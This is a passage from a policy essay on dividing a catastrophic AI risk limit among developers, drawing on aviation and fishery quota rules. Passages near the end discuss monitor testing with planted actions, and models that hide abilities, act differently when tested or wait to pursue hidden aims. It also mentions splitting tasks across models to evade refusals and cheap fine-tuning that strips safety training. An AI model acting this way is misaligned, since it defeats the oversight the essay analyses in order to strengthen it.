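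Finally, a limit is fair only if the company can meet it by its own conduct, and marginal shares can fail this test badly. Tarashev and colleagues modeled a hypothetical system of 20 equal banks in which ten became more exposed to common shocks while the other ten did not change. The risk assigned to the unchanged ten still rose by about a fifth. A bank's board can tolerate this because it can adjust the limits and still judge managers on what they control.

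A regulator of separate companies would have more trouble. In the forum example, if B and C stopped, total risk would fall from 89.28% to 72%, but A's share would rise from 29.76% to 72%. A developer that had kept just within a limit of 30% would then be at more than twice that limit because its rivals had stopped.

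## Shares that go out of date as capabilities and systems change

A developer can also exceed its share while its rivals stand still, because its own models have changed. The sixth condition, a system that holds still between revisions of the shares, can therefore fail in two ways:

- The risk behind a share changes. For example, a company's models get better at hacking while its share stays at 0.2% a year.
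- The holder of the share changes. For example, a customer retrains a model, and it is no longer clear whether the original developer's share covers the result.

### Modifying an aircraft and modifying a model

Aviation handles both problems by requiring a review of the safety assessment whenever someone changes an approved design. The FAA's guidance is meant for manufacturers and for "modifiers", such as a workshop that fits satellite internet to an old airliner. A company that makes a major change to another company's design needs its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate, and is responsible for that change.

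A specific party is therefore responsible for each major change. Between changes, the risk stays roughly constant, because the assessment allows for wear by assuming that mechanics inspect parts at set intervals.

The method fails if the regulator doesn't hear about a change. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still had the lower figure, and some FAA engineers learned of the higher one only after the first crash.

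An AI model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody changes the numbers it learned in training. Its developer may connect it to a web browser, let it remember earlier conversations or offer it to new users. The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 of 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

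Attackers who spend more on running a model can also get more out of it. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated company networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did better with more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and would probably have improved further with a bigger budget.

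Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a later version of Mythos Preview that completed one of AISI's simulations in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed to do.

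The EU code of practice comes closest to aviation's rule. A company that signs the code must update its report on a model if, for instance, new tools or extra computing power materially change what the model can do. But the company decides what counts as material, and it may not know about tools a customer has added.

### How quickly a margin runs out

Suppose a developer has a share of 0.2% a year, and assessors put its risk at 0.05%. It seems to have plenty of room. If the risk doubles every six months, however, the margin is gone in a year:

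| Months after the assessment | Risk per year at that moment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% |
| 18 | 0.4% |
| 24 | 0.8% |

For a share s, a measured risk r and a doubling time d, the general formula is:

time until the share is used up = d × log₂(s ÷ r)

Here that is 6 × log₂(4) = 12 months. The time grows only with the logarithm of the margin, so starting at half the risk, 0.025%, would have given the developer only six more months.

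The regulator also has to decide whether the share limits the current rate or the risk built up over a year. This developer's risk averages about 0.11% over the first twelve months, so the developer would pass a review of that year. Its total risk for the previous twelve months would not exceed the 0.2% share until about month 17, when its current rate would be about 0.37% a year, nearly twice the share. The developer would exceed a limit on the current rate five months earlier.

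### The pace of change in 2026

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The institute warned at the time that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

It then tested models on a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol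 failed every time.

The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do, which may be much more than the public versions allow.

Estimates of the trend have also gone out of date. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If risk grew at the same rate as task length, the developer in the example would use up its margin in 16 months on the first estimate and in about nine on the second.

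METR tracks a similar measure for software. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the horizon.

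ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even more abruptly. Frontier models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

None of these figures measures how quickly risk doubles. Defenders can use better models too, and progress is uneven. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Equal multiples of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

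A company can use up its share without trying to build anything dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

The rules for judging a model change quickly as well. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) three times in ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the July one changed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes were probably improvements, but if a regulator had defined a company's share by the April thresholds, someone would have had to check twice whether it still meant the same thing.

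### Whose share does a changed model use?

Even if a regulator kept every figure up to date, it might still not know which company's share a risk should count against. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where one company's responsibility ends when models are built into other products. There is no standard way to list the components a system depends on, or to record who is responsible where those components connect. They cite proposals for an AI "bill of materials", a list of a system's parts like those manufacturers keep for machines. Such a list would show who supplied each part, but a regulator would still have to decide who is responsible for the risk.

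Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, has the clearest rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. A matching rule for shares would count the risk from a modification against the modifier's share if it exceeded that threshold, and otherwise against the original developer's.

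A threshold set at a third of the original compute can miss cheap but dangerous changes. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That took far less than a third of the original compute. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, without any of them crossing the threshold. Aviation's test for a major change suits shares better because it depends on how the change affects the aircraft, regardless of how little the work cost.

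California's SB 53 counts later training toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a company that uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 6 × 10²⁵ to improve it is over the threshold. The company must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version. Counting later training stops developers from avoiding the law by training in stages. But the law doesn't cover a small company that uses little compute to alter a large company's model, because only the small company's own compute counts.

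Risk is harder to assign when a customer builds an agent from a developer's model, because the danger may come from the combination. Suppose a model alone poses a risk of 0.01% a year, and the risk rises to 0.04% when a customer gives it passwords and control of a payment network. The passwords and network pose no AI risk without the model. The added risk depends on both the abilities the developer created and the access the customer chose to give. The Shapley method would assign 0.025% to the developer and 0.015% to the customer. But most customers would have no share of the total limit to count their part against, and a regulator can't license every business that connects a model to its software. A workable rule might count the risk from uses the developer permits against the developer's share, and require customers to seek approval for a short list of dangerous connections.

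Several companies' models may each pass their own assessment and still be dangerous when used together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 how an attacker can exploit this by giving a well-protected model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and a weaker, unprotected model the parts that the first would refuse. The natural choice is to count the risk against whoever combined the models, but a criminal won't hold a share. If three developers instead each count the full joint risk of 0.06%, their entries add up to 0.18%. This keeps the total within the limit, but restricts developers three times as much as this risk requires.

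An open-weight release uses up part of the developer's share for years because copies stay in circulation. The developer would therefore have to count in advance the risk from users who remove the safeguards. Suppose it has a share of 0.2% a year and releases one model a year, each adding a lasting 0.04 percentage points to the annual risk. After five releases it has used the whole share and cannot release a sixth model unless the older ones become less dangerous. That may happen, since attackers will usually prefer the newest model and defenders will fix the weaknesses that old ones can find. But an old model could also become more dangerous as people write better tools for it.

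Assigning shares only to the companies at the frontier would not stop the shares from going out of date. In a study of open-weight models, the AI Security Institute found that they trailed frontier models in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

A model that a company uses only internally has an obvious owner, but outsiders may not know it exists. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk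 from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which could be well after its staff began using the model.

### Shares that expire

A regulator could keep shares up to date by giving each one an expiry date. Before the regulator renewed a share, the developer would have to show that it was still within the limit. If it couldn't, it would have to reduce its risk or stop. This would put the burden on the developer to prove that nothing important had changed.

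The share must also leave room for growth before the next review. Assessments take time as well. METR (2026), in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November the observations it had made by 23 September, about an early version of the model. Allowing a month and a half for such delays, the highest reading a regulator could accept for a 0.2% share is:

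0.2% × 2^(−(months between reviews + 1.5) ÷ doubling time)

| Time between reviews | If risk doubles every 6 months | If risk doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.119% | 0.092% |
| 6 months | 0.084% | 0.055% |
| 12 months | 0.042% | 0.019% |

With yearly reviews, the developer at 0.05% would fail, even though it uses only a quarter of its share today. Longer intervals between reviews therefore leave much of the limit unused.

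Frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Anthropic originally reassessed a model each time it had accumulated three months of improvements after its main training run. It lengthened this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and develop better methods. New tests may also take longer to build than the interval allows. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so the first time the institute tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved for "a lot longer".

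Expiry also makes investment riskier, because a company might spend three years building a data centre without knowing whether its next share will let it use the chips. And each renewal gives companies another chance to lobby for a larger share. The ozone treaty's parties made their adjustments over years, but an AI regulator would need a formula agreed in advance to avoid negotiating every few months.

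### Reassessment at capability steps

A regulator could instead require a new assessment whenever a model has improved by a set amount. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the compute used with gains in efficiency. A developer that doubled its compute and made training twice as efficient would reach it. Under this rule, developers whose models haven't improved wouldn't need to repeat their assessments.

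However, the regulator must be able to tell when a model reaches a step. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, so a rule requiring reassessment at each doubling would have been impossible to apply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The regulator would need to know a particular model's time horizon, which is less well established than the speed of progress. This problem may be growing, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to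 measure.

A model can also jump several steps at once, as OpenAI's did when it went from failing every attempt on Zero Energy to solving it every time. The regulator would then not learn that a reassessment was due until the developer had trained the model. Steps based on training would also not cover a new tool or a larger budget for running the model, so the rule would need separate triggers for those.

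Anthropic's current policy combines the two approaches. The company commits to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months, and to providing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

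### Shares attached to the company

The third option is to give the share to the company and count everything the company develops, releases or uses internally against it. The regulator then wouldn't need to set a new share for each version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's regular reports already work somewhat like this, since each covers all of the company's public models and its riskier internal ones.

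This settles who holds the share but doesn't stop the risk from growing, so the regulator would still need expiry dates or capability steps. The assessment also gets larger because it must cover the company's old and new models and what customers do with them.

A company that is responsible for how customers use its models has good reason to watch for misuse, but also to refuse fine-tuning and outside tools altogether. Refusing them could shut out small firms and independent safety researchers, while the company's own staff kept full access. The regulator could let customers take over part of the company's share of the risk limit, along with responsibility for their changes, as aviation does with firms that modify aircraft. It would then have to supervise those customers too.

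Open-weight models create a further problem because they can remain in use after their developer closes. If a company with a 0.2% share goes bankrupt while its released models still pose a risk of 0.12% a year, the regulator can safely give only 0.08% to someone else.

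## Setting limits by rule when the safe total is unknown: fisheries

A regulator that reviews shares every few months needs a way to set each new limit without negotiating again. Some fisheries use a harvest control rule. Nobody knows exactly how many fish there are or how many can safely be caught, so the countries involved agree in advance on a rule that turns each new estimate of the stock into a catch limit. ISSF's *Harvest control rules*, a glossary entry from a tuna conservation foundation, describes such a rule as a set of "pre-agreed management actions" tied to an indicator of the stock's condition.

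The countries set their percentage shares separately from the total catch, so they can argue about the shares without renegotiating the total. They also only have to agree on how to respond to the next estimate, not on the safe total itself.

### A simple rule

Suppose several countries fish one stock and agree not to fish at all if it falls below 100 units. If it is above 200, they may catch 20% of it. In between, the catch rate rises in a straight line:

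catch rate = 20% × (stock − 100) ÷ 100

One country holds a 40% share. Scientists estimate the stock at 150 in the first year and 180 in the second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock | 150 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 16% |
| Catch limit | 15 | 28.8 |
| Limit for the 40% holder | 6 | 11.5 |

The stock grew by a fifth, but the limit nearly doubled, because the countries applied a higher rate to a larger stock. If the stock fell from 180 back to 150, the limit would drop by almost half. Fishing companies dislike such swings, so many real rules cap how much the limit can change at one time.

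Suppose the first year's estimate was wrong and the true stock was 120. The right limit would have been 4.8, and the countries caught about three times that. Even so, 105 units remain to breed, and the next survey gives scientists another chance to notice the mistake. These repeated corrections make it tolerable not to know the safe total, but they fail if every survey is wrong in the same direction.

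### Allowing for uncertainty

The countries can protect themselves by using the low end of the estimate. If the scientists estimate the stock at 150 but it could plausibly be 130, the rule gives a catch rate of 6% and a limit of 7.8, about half the original 15.

US law takes this approach to the whales, dolphins and seals that fishing gear and ships kill by accident. It defines a "potential biological removal" level, which National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2026) gives as the most animals, beyond natural deaths, that people can remove from a population while still letting it reach or keep its best sustainable size. The formula is:

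limit = minimum population estimate × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

For the endangered North Atlantic right whale, NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis)* (2024) gives:

367 × ½ × 0.04 × 0.1 ≈ 0.73 deaths a year

Each term is either deliberately cautious or a substitute for an unknown value. The population figure of 367 whales is the low end of the agency's range, and its best estimate was 372. Nobody has measured the maximum growth rate, so the agency uses a default of 4%, from models of how fast whales and dolphins can breed. The recovery factor runs from 0.1 to 1, with the lowest values for the populations at greatest risk. A healthy population of the same size could have a limit of about 7 deaths a year.

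*Managing populations under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994* (Wade 1994) proposed using computer simulations to choose the minimum estimate and the recovery factor. According to *Application of potential biological removal methods to seabird populations*, the aim is for a depleted population to eventually have a 95% chance of exceeding half the number its habitat can support, provided its losses stay within the limit.

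Before 1994, officials waited for evidence that a population was shrinking. NOAA Fisheries says that experts needed 17 years to collect enough data to show that tuna boats had depleted the dolphins of the eastern tropical Pacific. Officials can now use the formula to set a limit from one survey and a default growth rate.

An estimated 14.8 adult and juvenile right whales died each year from 2018 to 2022, about 20 times the limit, and the agency assumes that people caused all of these deaths. Observers detected only 5.45 deaths and serious injuries a year. The agency also could not tell how many of the estimated deaths happened in US waters, so it could not have checked compliance with a national share. Exceeding the limit can lead to a plan for reducing deaths in fisheries, but it does not automatically close them, and the Pulitzer Center reports that Congress has blocked additional protections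 for right whales until 2029. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* gives a newer population estimate of 384, with deaths still too high for recovery.

Sometimes regulators have no usable population estimate. For harbour porpoises in the Bering Sea, the National Marine Fisheries Service calculated how small the population would have to be for the known deaths to exceed the limit. Old surveys of part of the porpoises' range gave minimum numbers 23 to 223 times higher. The agency accepted this margin, even though it thought the records very likely undercounted deaths. It did not accept a margin of only 3.6 times in the Gulf of Alaska.

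The regional councils that manage US ocean fisheries subtract a buffer instead. Scientists estimate the catch above which overfishing begins, then reduce it to allow for scientific uncertainty. The council may not set its limit above the result. On the Pacific coast, the council chooses an acceptable chance that the reduced figure is still too high, and its scientists assume a spread of errors, σ, that is wider for fish with poorer data. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an acceptable chance of 45% gives:

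reduced catch = estimated overfishing level × e^(−0.126σ)

For a chance of 10%, the 0.126 becomes 1.28. Starting from an estimate of 1,000 tonnes, the results are:

| Quality of the data | Catch with a 45% chance of overfishing | Catch with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good (σ = 0.5) | 939 tonnes | 527 tonnes |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 882 tonnes | 278 tonnes |
| Poor (σ = 2) | 778 tonnes | 77 tonnes |

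The Pacific council allows up to a 45% chance of overfishing, so its buffers are modest even when the data are poor. If it allowed only 10%, the buffer for poor data would cut the catch by more than nine tenths. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reference Points & Rules* recommends wider buffers for more vulnerable stocks and for greater uncertainty. Catastrophic AI risk would qualify for wider buffers on both grounds, so a limit based on this method could be close to zero.

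### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Scientists can test a rule before anyone fishes under it, using a method called management strategy evaluation. They build many computer models of the same stock, each with different assumptions about how fast the fish breed, how many die young, or how much illegal fishing there is. In each model, they simulate a survey with realistic errors, use the rule to set a catch limit, remove the catch and let the remaining fish breed. They repeat this for several simulated decades, then start again with the next model or the next rule.

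Suppose one rule yields 30 units a year in the model that scientists think most likely, but the stock collapses in 40% of runs if surveys overestimate its size. Another rule yields 24 units, and the stock collapses in no more than 8% of runs in any model. Managers would probably choose the second. It performs acceptably in every model, though it is not the best rule for any of them, so managers don't have to settle which model is right. Choosing a rule this way cannot protect against a danger that none of the models includes.

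### Southern bluefin tuna under two rules

Southern bluefin tuna grows slowly and sells for high prices as sushi. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) spent 2002 to 2011 developing a rule this way. By 2010, the breeding stock had fallen to about 5% of its original size. The first rule, the Bali Procedure of 2011, aimed for a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. The stock reached roughly that level in 2020.

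The Cape Town Procedure, adopted in 2019, keeps that aim and adds a second aim of a 50% chance of reaching 30% by 2035. It sets limits for three years at a time and caps each change at 3,000 tonnes in either direction. The models used to test it include plausible amounts of illegal catch.

| Years | Rule | Yearly catch limit | Breeding stock, compared with its original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Bali | 17,647 tonnes | about 20% in 2020 |
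| 2021–2023 | Cape Town | 17,647 tonnes | 23% in 2023 |
| 2024–2026 | Cape Town | 20,647 tonnes | 28% in 2026 |
| 2027–2029 | Cape Town | 23,647 tonnes | on course for the 30% target by 2028 |

The 2026 estimate ranges from 21% to 37%, but CCSBT puts fishing pressure at only about 55% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch. Governments had already cut the limit before adopting the first rule, so the rules don't fully explain the recovery. Still, the recovery is good evidence that countries can set a shared limit by formula for more than a decade. Since 2018 the limit has only risen or stayed level, so the recovery does not show that countries would accept a cut.

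Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, show how the formula produced the latest limit. It combines three kinds of evidence:

new limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult-trend term) × young-fish term

The catch-rate term depends on how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. The four-year average was 1.99 on the rule's index, above the upper threshold of 1.42, so the term is 0.9 × (1.99 ÷ 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.361.

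To estimate the trend in adult numbers, scientists compare DNA from many fish to find parents, offspring and half-siblings. Close relatives turn up more often when there are fewer adults. They had found 119 parent–offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons, and the estimated trend added 0.008.

For the young fish, they take DNA from two-year-olds, release them and see how many turn up again in later catches. The average estimate was 1.83 million two-year-olds. The rule leaves the limit alone if this number is between 1 million and 2.6 million, so the term was 1:

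20,647 × (1 + 0.361 + 0.008) × 1 ≈ 28,280 tonnes

That would have been a rise of 37%, but the cap held it to 3,000 tonnes, for a limit of 23,647.

The young-fish term cuts the limit more sharply than it raises it. If the average fell 20% below the lower threshold, the term would cut the limit by 28%. If the average rose 20% above the upper threshold, the term would raise the limit by only about 5%. However, the 3,000-tonne cap would also prevent most of that 28% cut, which is a serious weakness if a stock is crashing.

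Countries therefore need a procedure for situations the rule was not built for. In 2026, scientists declared "exceptional circumstances" because the latest catch rate was so high. CCSBT reports that they judged the risk to the fish to be low and left the limit unchanged. Missing data caused a smaller problem when Covid restrictions prevented the 2020 count of young fish. The rule gave that year no weight, and CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet evaluated how such gaps affect the rule.

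The same document lists each member's percentage, with Japan and Australia at 35.5643% each, so the higher total would automatically raise each of their limits from 7,341 to 8,408 tonnes. But Indonesia wanted a larger share. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) explains that members disagreed about how to divide the catch, not about its total. Even so, they postponed both decisions to 2026, when they approved the total and amended the rules on shares. The delay did little harm because the timetable leaves a year between calculating a limit and applying it.

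### When ministers overrode a rule

Herring in the Baltic Sea show what can happen when a rule becomes inconvenient. Under EU law, ministers must set each catch limit so that the breeding stock has less than a 5% chance of falling below a danger line. Baltic Sea Centre's *Q&A* (2026), from Stockholm University, and Hamrén (2025), in *Sweden voted against excessive herring quotas*, describe what ministers did in October 2025:

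| Herring stock | Highest limit the rule allowed for 2026 | Limit ministers set | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Baltic (including Russia's quota) | 103,073 tonnes | 123,463 tonnes | 20% |
| Gulf of Bothnia | 25,500 tonnes | 39,100 tonnes | 53% |

The ministers could point to scientific advice for both figures. For the Gulf of Bothnia, ICES's headline advice was a catch of 55,869 to 62,648 tonnes, which carried a 9% to 10% chance of crossing the danger line. ICES writes its headline advice to criteria from the European Commission, which do not necessarily include the 5% rule. The ministers compared their decision with the higher of the two scientific figures.

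Fifteen EU countries want to change the rule because, they argue, it overlaps with another part of the law and can cause abrupt, drastic cuts. The Baltic Sea Centre replies that the two provisions do not conflict, because one depends on the present stock and the other on the forecast. The complaint about abrupt cuts is stronger, since in 2023 the rule led the Commission to propose a ban on all targeted herring fishing in both areas. A sloping rule like the one in the first example would have given fishers some warning, but only if ministers had begun cutting catches while the stocks were still fairly large.

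By mid-2026, both stocks had grown. In October, ministers raised the central Baltic limit by 71%, which they said was still below the scientists' level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). The growth does not show that the earlier decision was right, because the central Baltic limit had carried about a 6% chance of crossing the danger line, and a good outcome was likely whether or not that risk was worth taking.

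A rule can also fail because nobody has divided its total into shares. In the Indian Ocean, the rule for skipjack tuna set a limit of 470,029 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020, but boats caught 30% more than that in 2018. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC, 2021) warned that the rule could meet its aims only if members kept to its limits. The main skipjack fleets have since received individual limits. IOTC (2025) puts the 2024 catch about 4,000 tonnes below the new total, mainly because the Maldives reported an unusually small catch.

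### A feedback rule for AI

An AI regulator could use the same method without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. It might tie limits on companies' total computing power or number of customers to incident rates, monitoring quality or safety test results.

For example, outside testers could secretly plant dangerous actions among the things a company's AI agents do and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch fewer than 90%, total computing power may not grow before the next review. If they catch more than 98%, it may grow by 40%. Between those two results, the permitted growth rises linearly from 0% to 40%. Starting from a total of 100 units, a result of 94% would allow growth of 20%, to 120 units, and a company with a 25% share could use 30 of them. If the next result were 92%, the total could grow by 10%, to 132 units, and that company could use 33.

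The regulator could account for uncertainty by using the low end of each result's plausible range. If the monitors catch 188 of 200 planted actions, the measured rate is 94%, but the true rate could plausibly be just under 90%, so the regulator would allow no growth. If they catch 1,880 of 2,000, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 93%, which would allow growth of roughly 14%. Companies would then have a reason to pay for better tests. The regulator should also treat missing results as bad ones because, although a pandemic stopped the tuna survey, a company might withhold a result that was embarrassing.

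Unlike countries that fish one stock, each AI company has its own monitors. If the regulator averaged their results, a careful company could lose computing power because a rival's monitors were poor. If it gave each company a limit based only on its own results, the total could grow as new companies joined. The regulator could compromise by basing the total on the average result and reducing the share of any company that scored below a minimum.

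The southern bluefin stock could recover from 5% of its original size because fish breed when boats leave enough of them in the sea. Recovery isn't certain, however, and two Baltic cod stocks and one herring stock remain collapsed even though targeted fishing has stopped. Still, fishery managers usually have time to correct one year's mistake, whereas the first AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Reducing computing power would not remove the abilities of models already trained or recover stolen copies.

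Biologists don't know exactly how fast right whales can multiply, but they know enough about whale reproduction to choose a reasonable default for the marine mammal formula. AI regulators have no similar figure for how much additional computing power or use society can safely absorb. They would have to choose the thresholds of 90% and 98% by judgement. They would also have to review results far more often than the tuna commission does, because AI abilities can change greatly within months.

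Near misses may not track the danger either. Fewer reported incidents could mean that companies have become safer, that staff have stopped reporting, or that models have become better at hiding what they do. In the last two cases, the rule would loosen the limit just when it should tighten it. Fishery managers have made this mistake of relying on a misleading indicator. Off Newfoundland in the 1980s, trawlers kept finding dense groups of cod, so their catch rates looked healthy while the stock was shrinking. Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

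### What would make an indicator trustworthy

Supporters of a feedback rule could reply that the regulator doesn't need to wait for catastrophes, because it could track leading indicators, which change before serious harm occurs. Examples include how often monitors miss planted actions, how often agents try to get around restrictions, and how long a company takes to fix a known weakness. These events are common enough to count, and a company can respond to a bad result while the damage is still small.

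Researchers would first have to show that the indicators predict harm. They could compare each company's results in one quarter with its incidents in the next, using outside reports of incidents so that a company couldn't improve its record by staying silent. If companies whose monitors missed more planted actions later had more break-ins or unauthorised actions, that would be useful evidence. Researchers would also need to check that the indicators change early enough to act on, because a week's warning before an accident is of little use in a quarterly rule.

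The link would still have to hold once it was used to set limits. When a company's computing power depends on catching planted actions, the company has a reason to train its monitors on the tricks testers use most. Testers would need to keep inventing new tricks and periodically check that better scores still went with fewer real incidents. They would also need evidence that models behave the same way when they suspect a test as when they don't.

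Even an indicator that passed these tests might predict only ordinary harms. An agent may take minor unauthorised actions because it misunderstands its instructions, while a catastrophe might require a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity. To argue that minor incidents give warning of catastrophes, researchers would have to show that the two share causes, perhaps by training models with hidden aims and checking whether the usual indicators change before the models act on those aims.

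Management strategy evaluation could help to choose a rule despite these doubts. Researchers could simulate how each rule would perform if danger grows mainly with computing power, if it grows mainly with better training methods, and if models hide their abilities so well that tests can't detect them. In the last case, every rule that raises the limit after good test results would do badly. Fisheries scientists can use decades of data to discard implausible models of a stock, but AI researchers don't yet have grounds to rule out AI models hiding their abilities this well.

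A cautious regulator could lower the limit when unproven indicators gave bad results but not raise it when they gave good ones. This would go further than the tuna rule, which responds more strongly to bad news about young fish than to good news. It would protect against false reassurance, but companies would have to accept that the limit could not rise until someone had shown that good results meant less danger.
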